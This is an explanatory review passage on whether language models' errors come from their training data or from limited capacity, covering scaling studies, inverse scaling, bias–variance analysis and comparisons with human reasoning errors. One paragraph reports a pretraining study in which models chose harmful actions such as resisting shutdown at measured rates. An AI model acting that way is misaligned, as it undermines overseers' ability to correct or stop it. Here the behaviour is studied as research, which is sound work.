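The finding that instruction tuning strengthens cognitive biases is compatible with the cross-tuning result, because the earlier study compared models before and after tuning, whereas the clustering compares only tuned models. If both instruction datasets raised a score by 0.3 in every model, the distances between models would not change, so the clustering would not show the effect. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky suggest that pretraining leaves a latent tendency and tuning affects how strongly it appears in the answers.

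Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a similar division by testing Olmo-3-7B after each stage of its training. They looked for repeated answers to questions with many possible answers, such as a request for a random popular butterfly, rather than for classic cognitive biases. They called a preference for one answer deep if it survived when they put the question in other everyday settings, and shallow otherwise. The pretrained model had deep preferences on 9.8% of questions and shallow ones on 8.0%. After all later stages, the figures were 12.6% and 38.9%. Most of the deep preferences thus seem to date from pretraining, while later training mainly added shallow ones.

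A pretrained model's tendencies can also weaken with more fine-tuning data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They built these from Llama and Gemma models with identical settings, using either of two human preference datasets. The Llama versions favoured words about achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Switching datasets made little difference, but adding data narrowed the gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to close most of it. With models based on Qwen, a gap remained even then.

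### What "pretraining" includes

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining corpora. OLMo has 7 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token, while T5 has 11 billion, a different architecture, and learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Their fine-tuning settings also differed. OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps with 128 examples per step, and T5 for about 16,000 steps with 64. Any of these differences could cause models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model to have similar bias scores. Cross-tuning can therefore trace a cognitive bias to the pretrained model, but it cannot show whether the bias comes from the pretraining data or from limited capacity.

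Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are a closer match, since they are about the same size and were both trained to predict the next token. Size and training objective are therefore unlikely to explain the grouping by pretrained model in that comparison. But the two models still differ in corpus, training tokens and details of architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

A direct test would be to pretrain one architecture on two corpora and then give both models identical instruction tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky describe this experiment but call it "costly and unrealistic". No published study seems to have done it for cognitive biases, but other studies have used parts of the design to examine different behaviour.

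The closest experiment to this design is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether text about AI affects how models behave as AI assistants. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, using about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours per model, on corpora that differed only in their text about AI. The models then chose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as resisting shutdown. The model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained without most text about AI and 9% for the model trained with added invented stories of AIs behaving well. After identical later training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added stories.

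The architecture was the same, so the data probably caused these differences. But the effects of a corpus don't always last through later training. Adding stories of AIs behaving badly raised the harmful share from 45% to 51%, yet after later training that model did better than the ordinary one. The reported error bars reflect different prompt wordings, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how much results vary with the seed.

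Smaller experiments need much less compute. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, used four H100 chips to pretrain three architectures on each of three corpora, with 89 billion tokens per model. They measured whether the models wrote more positively or negatively about people of different genders and ethnicities than Wikipedia does. Models trained on the medical corpus tended to write more neutrally about ethnicity, while those trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, tended to be more positive. This suggests that the corpus had an effect across architectures, although they trained only one model for each combination. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) examines two corpora used to train small language models. Both represent men more than women, and the resulting models are biased in the same direction. This is consistent with the models inheriting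 the bias from the data, but testing that would require a corpus that represents women more than men.

A two-corpus experiment on cognitive biases would need several pretraining seeds per corpus, because changing the fine-tuning seed alone changed the scores substantially. The models would also need to be large enough to understand the test questions. Otherwise, they could score near zero whatever their corpora contained.

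## Varying model size and compute while the data stay fixed

An experimenter can keep the corpus fixed and change the size of the network. A capacity-limited error should become rarer as the network grows, while the rate of an inherited error should stay the same or move closer to the error's frequency in the corpus.

In the invented question from earlier, 60% of writers repeat a misconception, 30% give the right answer and 10% make some other error. The small model gave the misconception a probability of 34%. As models trained on the same text get larger, this probability should rise towards 60% and level off there. Imitation alone could not explain a rise well past 60%. Under greedy decoding the change is more abrupt, because the model's answer switches from right to wrong as soon as the misconception becomes the most probable answer.

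### What has to stay fixed

Size is rarely the only difference between the models in a family. Developers often train larger models on more text, so these models have fewer data gaps as well as more capacity. The order of the text and the number of passes over it also affect what a model retains. Fine-tuning may differ between sizes. Some developers use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, so the small model can pick up the large one's mistakes.

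*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the amount of training text for several model families that appear in early studies of model size.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | 300 billion at every size |
| Anthropic research models | 13 million to 52 billion | 400 billion at every size |
| Gopher | 44 million to 280 billion | 300 billion, but 325 billion for the largest |
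| Chinchilla | 400 million to 70 billion | 199 billion to 1,340 billion |
| PaLM | 1 billion to 540 billion | 40 billion for the smallest, 780 billion for the others |

GPT-3 and the Anthropic models come closest to a fair comparison, but training every size on the same amount of text doesn't guarantee the same text in the same order, and outsiders can't check because the corpora are private. The research group EleutherAI designed its open Pythia models so that every size trained on the same public text in the same order. Krestnikov's networks also meet this stricter standard, since all sizes trained on the same corpora with planted errors for the same number of steps. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which several recent experiments use, don't meet it because the smaller ones learned partly from the outputs of larger ones.

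### Popular misconceptions in larger models

Lin and colleagues found the inverse scaling they had predicted on *TruthfulQA*. In the GPT-Neo/J family, open models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that mirrors reflect light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, which answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

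The mirror example also shows a weakness in the scoring. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and so does an irrelevant remark about glass. Larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. But evasive answers can't explain the whole trend, because it also appeared when the test compared the probabilities that models assigned to fixed true and false answers. On that version, the GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million. No model did significantly better than guessing, so the small models' higher scores were not a sign of knowledge.

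The choice of questions could also have produced the trend. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437 of the final 817. This filtering lowers the largest model's score relative to the others even if imitation plays no part. However, the GPT-Neo/J models were not used in the filtering and showed a similar decline. Lin and colleagues also made control questions by changing one to three words in each original to produce ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these controls in every family. Rewording the original questions made little difference.

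Odd phrasing is therefore an unlikely cause. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might have some other weakness related to the meaning of the questions. They also did not count how often each false answer occurs in the training text, so the link to that text is an inference.

Later results show that the decline reverses at larger sizes. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared successive sizes in 14 families, including Pythia. Among smaller models, *TruthfulQA* scores fell as reasoning scores rose. Beyond a certain size, which varied 60-fold between families, both rose together. This recovery would not be expected if larger models only matched their corpus more closely. Larger models may become better at recognising which kinds of text are reliable, as Joshi and colleagues' small networks did with authors, and treat a test question as belonging to reliable text. Two families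 trained on curated data, Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline at any size tested. This is consistent with errors inherited from the data, but curated corpora differ from ordinary ones in many ways.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with size in every family. Models with under a billion parameters scored below chance on *TruthfulQA*. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, scored 22.4%, while guessing would give about 26%. In these newer families, the misconceptions tested by *TruthfulQA* misled even the smallest models, and larger models partly overcame them. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may also have seen the answers in training.

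### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize. The organisers tested models trained with roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, including private models, to make sure that a task did not just exploit the quirks of one model family. They also checked that people agreed with the answer key, since larger models would almost certainly score worse if right answers were marked as wrong.

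McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the results.

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt ("strong prior") | 4 | Ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", as instructed |
| Imitation of unwanted patterns in the data | 1 | Judging a form of argument that people often get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one ("distractor task") | 4 | Answering a question that contains "not" |
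| Correct but misleading examples in the prompt | 2 | Judging whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won |

McKenzie and colleagues attribute only one winning task, Modus Tollens, to the imitation of errors, and it is weak evidence. A typical question states "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", then asks whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get such arguments wrong, so the corpus may contain the mistake. In most model families, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. However, the right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes", so a slight change in a model's preference for one word can move its accuracy from one extreme to the other. When they followed models of fixed size through training, accuracy on this task flipped several times.

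The strong-prior tasks do not depend on false training data either, since "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" is the correct saying. When people write an instruction to end the saying with "heavy", the text that follows probably obeys it, so a perfect imitator would take the instruction into account. The larger models seem to have learned the familiar phrase better than how an instruction changes what comes next.

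### How an easier task can lower the score

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate the distractor-task account with NeQA, a winning task made by adding "not" to ordinary questions. One question reads "A beagle is not a type of _____?" and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Performance could change with size in three stages:

1. A small model can't handle the format, so it guesses.
2. A medium-sized model connects beagles with dogs but ignores the "not", so it confidently chooses "dog".
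3. A large enough model takes the "not" into account and chooses "pigeon".

A simple formula shows how this produces a falling curve. Let t be the share of questions on which a model can do the real task, and d the share of the remaining questions on which it can do the distractor. Suppose it does the real task whenever it can, otherwise does the distractor if it can, and otherwise guesses between two options. Then

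accuracy = t + ½ · (1 − t) · (1 − d)

With invented values, the curve falls steeply before it rises.

| Model | Real task, t | Distractor, d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 5% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Large | 90% | 95% | 90% |

The corpus in this example need not contain any false statements about beagles. The medium-sized model makes more errors than the small model, but its errors are capacity-limited, because a larger model trained on the same data avoids them. A falling curve therefore does not show that an error is inherited.

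The distractor account predicts that errors will eventually disappear as models grow, while the imitation account predicts that they will level off near their frequency in the corpus. If the error rate is still falling at the largest size tested, the result fits both accounts.

### When larger models recover

Wei and colleagues ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout. The table gives accuracy (%) on the six U-shaped tasks and on Redefine, where accuracy kept falling.

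| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect (judging bets) | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs (rounding numbers) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| NeQA (negated questions) | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Memo Trap (altered sayings) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Resisting Correction (repeating typos) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
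| Redefine (using π = 462, for example) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

The recovery is often partial. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did worse than the smallest. The smallest is also a poor baseline, because it trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. Without it, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens rises with size, so PaLM does not show both the decline and the recovery on these three tasks when the amount of data is fixed. The decline is not just an effect of unequal data, however, because McKenzie and colleagues found a strong decline on Hindsight Neglect in the Anthropic models, which all trained on 400 billion tokens.

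Wei and colleagues suggest a distractor for each task but describe these suggestions as speculative and did not test them. For Modus Tollens, the proposed distractor includes repeating common human errors, so the two accounts overlap.

Changing the prompt provides better evidence that some of these errors were not determined by the training data. With one solved example in the prompt, the largest PaLM scored 61.7% on NeQA. With the same parameters and training data, it scored 89.0% when the example also explained the reasoning, which led the model to write out its own steps before answering. The explanation did not help the models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the extra computation apparently helped only networks large enough to use it.

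### Recent models and longer reasoning

By 2025, models trained to reason at length before answering did well on most of the contest tasks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and on most tasks accuracy stayed level or rose as the models reasoned longer. On Memo Trap, however, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

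Gema and colleagues built new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model has to count two games, a board game and a video game, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. In one long attempt, it took the 13 from "13% probability", multiplied it by 2 and answered 26. That answer does not reflect a common human misconception, so more computation can make a model less accurate without bringing out an inherited one.

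Some of the results could instead arise because early mistakes make responses longer, as the model tries to correct them. When the models chose their own reasoning length, Gema and colleagues ranked five responses to each question from shortest to longest. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest responses and 30% for the longest.

Answer length may also affect comparisons between model sizes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1% and larger models averaged 41.5%. According to the paper's title, limiting answer length reverses such rankings. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the study selected problems that showed it.

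### Splitting error into statistical bias and variance

Accuracy does not show whether a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. To find out, Hägele and colleagues put each question to a model at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they combined ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt with three samples for each set. One of their formulas, based on the Brier score, is

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f̄ − f‖²

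Here y is a list with 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, f is the same kind of list for one attempt, and f̄ is the average of f over all attempts. The left side is the error, and the right side is the squared statistical bias plus the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". Their main results use a similar formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with much the same outcome.

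A frequency-matching model of the invented corpus, sampled at temperature 1, gives the right answer 30% of the time, the misconception 60% and the other error 10%. Its squared bias is 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.86. Its variance is 1 − (0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.54, or 39% of the total. Under greedy decoding, the same model always gives the misconception, so its variance is zero. All its errors are inherited with either decoding method.

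To compare model sizes, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and the improvement was fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. Its share tended to rise on the hardest questions, because bias fell about as fast as it did on easier ones while variance fell much more slowly. This rise is noisy, and although Gemma 3 models also showed it, Llama 3 models did not on MMLU.

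The fall in bias suggests that many of the smaller models' consistent errors were capacity-limited, since misconceptions inherited from the data should have remained in the larger models. But Qwen3 models of different sizes also differ in their later training, so capacity may not be the only cause.

### Networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on data they generated themselves. They wrote a program, called an optimizer, that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions:

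F(x) = ½ · (x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The lowest point is b, and the matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The program starts at a random point and takes short downhill steps of equal length. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each and wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits. They then trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to predict each step from the current position. The networks had from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. In the test, each network took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

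In this test, statistical bias measures how far the end points are from the minimum on average, and variance measures how widely they scatter. The networks used greedy decoding, so a second run from the same point would end in the same place, and the scatter comes from the different starting points.

Bias shrank much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

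The demonstrations were also essentially correct. A program with a fixed step length can't settle exactly on the minimum, but a perfect imitator would miss it only slightly. The small networks' much larger bias was therefore capacity-limited. This shows that a network can make consistent errors without learning them from its data. Someone who saw only where a small network ended up could easily have blamed faulty demonstrations.

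### Averaging repeated attempts

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts. For the frequency-matching model above, averaging 32 samples would cut the variance from 0.54 to about 0.02 and leave the squared bias at 0.86.

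An error that disappears with averaging could still be inherited, because averaging removes mistakes copied from many writers, just as a vote among chess players removes scattered blunders. Averaging does not remove a wrong answer that the model gives most often, but the model may give it either because it is also the most common answer in the corpus or because the network lacks the capacity to do better.

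Hägele and colleagues suggest a further split that comes closer to the distinction between inherited and capacity-limited errors:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The part they call "mesa" is the model's average departure from its training objective. The part they call "spec" is the departure of that objective from what its designers intended. In pretraining, the objective is to match the corpus distribution q. If the designers want true answers, the split becomes

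f̄ − y = (f̄ − q) + (q − y)

The last term is the error of a model that matched its corpus perfectly, so it corresponds to inherited error. The term f̄ − q includes the effects of limited capacity and of anything else that keeps the model from matching its corpus.

The two parts can partly cancel because each is a list of positive and negative numbers. In the invented example, the small model gave the three answers probabilities of 36%, 34% and 30%. Its squared bias is 0.62, lower than the perfect imitator's 0.86, even though its departure from the corpus adds a bias of its own. Measuring the parts separately requires knowing q, which is possible with planted errors but rarely with web text.

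Hägele and colleagues did not measure this split. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were well specified. Where an objective is wrong, they expect the "spec" part to dominate as models improve, because variance and the "mesa" part should both approach zero. For pretraining, this would mean that inherited errors remain when capacity is no longer a limit.

### Reasoning can make wrong answers agree

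Errors can become more consistent even when neither the training data nor the parameters change. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with themselves by switching their reasoning mode on and off. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, would be identical:

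C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is the number of times wrong answer a occurs. If a model gives six wrong answers, four identical and two unique, C is 12/30, or 0.4. The table shows averages for three of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8 billion | 0.509 | 0.379 |
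| MATH-500 | 32 billion | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 8 billion | 0.263 | 0.141 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 32 billion | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8 billion | 0.771 | 0.650 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32 billion | 0.744 | 0.609 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers agreed with each other more often when reasoning was on. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so the problems a model still got wrong might have differed in kind. To check this, Althoubi kept only the problems on which each mode gave at least two wrong answers. The result held in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

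The extra computation is a more direct explanation for the greater agreement with reasoning on, since a chain of reasoning may lead to the same wrong conclusion each time. If agreement were a sign of inheritance, the same network would have more inherited errors when it reasoned. This is also possible, because the network learned its two modes partly from different fine-tuning examples, and reasoning could bring out errors inherited from those examples.

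Hägele and colleagues also divided a model's responses to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half. This does not necessarily conflict with Althoubi's result, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model gives the right answer five times out of eight and the same wrong answer three times. C is 1 because all its wrong answers agree, yet variance still makes up 62.5% of its error because the model switches between right and wrong. The studies also make different comparisons, since Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning by the same model. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

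Althoubi also cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that errors a model repeats in all of 15 samples were as common or more common in larger models. Inherited misconceptions would produce this pattern, but so would distractor tasks that none of the models was yet large enough to avoid. Repeated sampling can't separate the two because it compares a model's answers only with one another, not with what people wrote.

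## Comparing model errors with human errors

If a model learned its errors from human writing, it should make the same errors as people on the same questions. Researchers can test this without access to the training data, which makes the comparison useful for studying commercial models. But some agreement can arise by chance. Two test-takers who each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on about 82% of them, even if their errors are independent.

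### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this problem when they compared people with image-recognition networks. Their measure, error consistency, uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic for the agreement between two raters. If a person's accuracy is p, a model's is m and their errors are unrelated, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on this share of the questions:

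expected = p · m + (1 − p) · (1 − m)

Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative when the two agree less than chance would produce.

A person who is right on 71% of questions and a model that is right on 61% would be expected to agree on 0.71 × 0.61 + 0.29 × 0.39 ≈ 0.546 of them if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) ≈ 0.34. Out of 100 questions, both are then right on 51 and both are wrong on 19, compared with about 43 and 11 if their errors were unrelated. The evidence that they are alike is therefore about eight extra shared successes and eight extra shared failures, rather than the full 70% agreement.

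A difference in accuracy also limits kappa. This person and this model can agree on at most 90 questions in 100, so kappa cannot exceed 0.78. If the model were right 90% of the time, the maximum would fall to 0.43, even if the person also made every one of the model's mistakes. A more accurate model can therefore look less human because it makes fewer errors.

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks agreed with one another more than people did. The networks' agreement with people was close to chance for two of three kinds of altered image. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low agreement with people partly to the gap in accuracy, and the very high agreement between networks to biases in how they choose answers. *LAION-C* (2025) reports agreement (kappa) of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer image models and people.

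### The same wrong answer

Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right. When a question has several wrong answers, checking which one the model gives is more informative. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) did this with 3,202 four-option exam questions, each answered by at least 50 students. A model that guessed at random among the three wrong options would pick the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, picked it in 51.6% of its errors, and larger models did so in up to 59%.

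The correlation between model and student errors depended strongly on how the models were tested. When models chose a letter from a list of options, the probabilities they gave to wrong options correlated with the students' choices at 0.28–0.37. When Liu and colleagues instead measured the probability of each answer's wording, without showing the list, the correlation was only 0.13–0.18.

The rise from 51.6% to 59% does not show that larger models imitate students better. Larger models get fewer questions wrong (1,078 for a model with 3 billion parameters, against 1,781 for the smallest), and the questions they still miss may be those with one especially plausible wrong option. Good test writers also base wrong options on common misunderstandings, and a model could choose such an option even if it had never been trained on a student's mistake.

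### Logic problems with known human fallacies

Psychologists have studied errors in syllogisms since the early 20th century, so experimenters know which mistakes to expect. A syllogism has two premises, such as "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists". *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested four sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family, on all 64 types of syllogism and compared the results with existing answers from 139 people. The models had only been pretrained. On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, people were right about 50% of the time and the best model about 75%.

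The syllogism types on which the models did badly were a subset of those that people find hard. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% give the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. Models of every size also did very badly on this type, and their accuracy fell as size increased. On other types that people find hard, the larger models were usually right. Llama 2 models had an average accuracy close to that of people but failed on some syllogisms that people find easy, so comparing average accuracy is not enough.

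For the remaining 37 types, the correct response is "nothing follows", and the PaLM 2 models almost never gave it. People also avoid this response, but much less. The people had a short training phase and the models did not. The prompt, which told the models to think step by step, made the problem worse. Eisape and colleagues describe another way of asking that does elicit the response. Without matched instructions, an experimenter could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a lack of capacity.

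The form of the question also mattered in *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), which tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 61 problems for the fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. When asked what follows from the premises, the models produced a predicted fallacy on 18%, 33% and 34% of the problems. When asked whether the predicted conclusion follows, they accepted a fallacy on 18%, 23% and 20%, with no significant change. The increase depends on having the model produce its own conclusion. It has no single clear cause, because the three models differed in more than size.

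The theory behind these predictions suggests how a model could make human-like errors without copying them. It proposes that people treat one premise as a question and the next as its answer. Suppose a hand of cards contains either an ace and a queen or a king and a jack, and you learn that it contains an ace. Most people conclude that it contains a queen, although it could hold a king, a jack and an ace. The same shortcut gives the right answer when the first premise is "if there is an ace, there is a king". Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that a model could learn the shortcut from correct reasoning and then misapply it.

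Such an error would look human without being inherited from the data. It would be a data-gap error if the corpus had too few cases to show where the shortcut fails, and a capacity-limited error if a larger network could have learned this from the same text.

Both researchers later worked on a larger study that used the same theory. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used software to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in invented situations, such as an alchemist testing substances, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They then tested 38 models and ranked them by Chatbot Arena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

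Higher-rated models made a larger share of the errors that the theory predicts, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.027). The trend is weak, and the rating accounts for about 13% of the variation between models. Neither overall accuracy, which averaged 40.6%, nor the absolute rate of fallacies was significantly related to the rating. The study had no human participants, so "human-like" means that an answer matches the theory, not that people gave that answer to these problems.

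Reversing the order of the premises turned a significant share of the fallacies into correct answers in 27 of the 38 models. People also commit such fallacies less often in the reversed order. But Richardson and colleagues tested the reversal on problems where a model had already committed a fallacy, and some of those fallacies might have disappeared if they had asked again with the premises in their original order.

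### Everyday situations

In a more closely matched comparison, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and 46 language models the same 433 short problems with the same question. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around, and the solver has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The correct answer is north. The main group had 142 people. One remaining difference was that people read each problem before the two options appeared, while the models received everything at once.

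People were right 71% of the time, and gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best predicted theirs, was right 61% of the time. The kappa example above uses these accuracies. The table compares people and the model on several types of problem. The model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right option's probability to the wrong option's, so a negative score means that the model gave the wrong option a higher probability.

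| Type of problem | People correct (%) | gemma-4-12b score |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92 | 15.7 |
| An action leaves the state unchanged | 79 | 2.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88 | 12.0 |
| An action does not move the object | 70 | −1.0 |
| In front or behind, distant landmark | 75 | 4.5 |
| In front or behind, nearby object | 67 | 1.3 |
| Compass direction, distant landmark | 64 | −2.5 |
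| Compass direction, nearby object | 58 | −7.3 |

Across all 22 combinations of problem type and question format, the correlation between people and the model was 0.89. Averages like these hide much of the disagreement on single questions. In a second set of problems, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object in each scenario, and the correlation was 0.40.

The second set also showed how much irrelevant details affect people. When Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table gets colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Some of these answers may be sensible readings of an odd text, since a writer who mentions a stew and a stove probably means that Ali is about to heat the stew. The researchers acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. If people and models both read a problem the way its wording suggests, their "errors" will agree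 whether or not the models copied people.

How closely a model can match people is limited by how closely people match one another. To estimate this limit, the researchers tried to predict each participant's answers, first from the participants' average and then from gemma-4-12b. In 15 of the 22 combinations, the model did about as well as the average, so a better model of human answers could hardly have matched people more closely in those cases. Participants in a second group were later shown the questions they had missed a second time. The paper gives the size of this group as both 70 and 49. Their scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and a first error raised the odds of a second by a factor of about 3.8, so many of the errors were stable, not just lapses of attention.

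The researchers then examined the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, to find which were responsible for the similarity. For each problem they wrote three variants that changed an irrelevant detail, such as "painting" to "mountain", and three that changed the relation and therefore the correct answer, such as "north" to "south". They copied each head's activations from a variant into the model's run on the original problem and measured how much the model's preference shifted. They found that some heads were sensitive to content and others to the abstract relation.

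Across 15 models, switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance to people much more than switching off the abstract heads or a random selection. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because both match patterns in the content of a problem. But switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy the most. These heads may be more important to the model in general, and a badly damaged model will stop resembling people whatever caused the resemblance.

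The experiment also does not show where the models' sensitivity to content comes from. Few people are likely to have written that stew on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove, so the models probably did not copy that mistake. More likely, they learned to associate stews with stoves because the corpus often mentions them together in correct sentences, and people learned the same association from experience.

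The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched people less well because they avoided mistakes that people often make. As with kappa, some of this mismatch is unavoidable when a model rarely errs. However, DeepSeek-R1 still showed some sensitivity to human difficulty, writing longer reasoning on the problems that more people got wrong.

### Reasoning effort as a test of resource limits

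Some models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Changing it does not alter the parameters or training data, so an error that disappears with more reasoning is capacity-limited. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to study how limited computation changes the kind of error as well as the number.

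Their problems come from ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Over 1,700 people had already attempted these puzzles. The researchers reconstructed the rule behind each wrong answer in three steps:

1. They started from a short program that carries out the correct rule.
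2. A language model looked at the wrong grid and proposed changes to a few lines of the program.
3. They ran the changed program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong grid, with at most two differing cells allowed in all but the smallest grids.

Reconstructing a program that gives the same wrong answer worked for 49% of the human errors and 52–63% of the model errors. The solver may still have reached that answer in a different way.

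In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape instead. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third. Choosing by the wrong feature was the most common human error, at 45% of those reconstructed. About 21% of the reconstructed human errors came from rules that fit only some of the examples.

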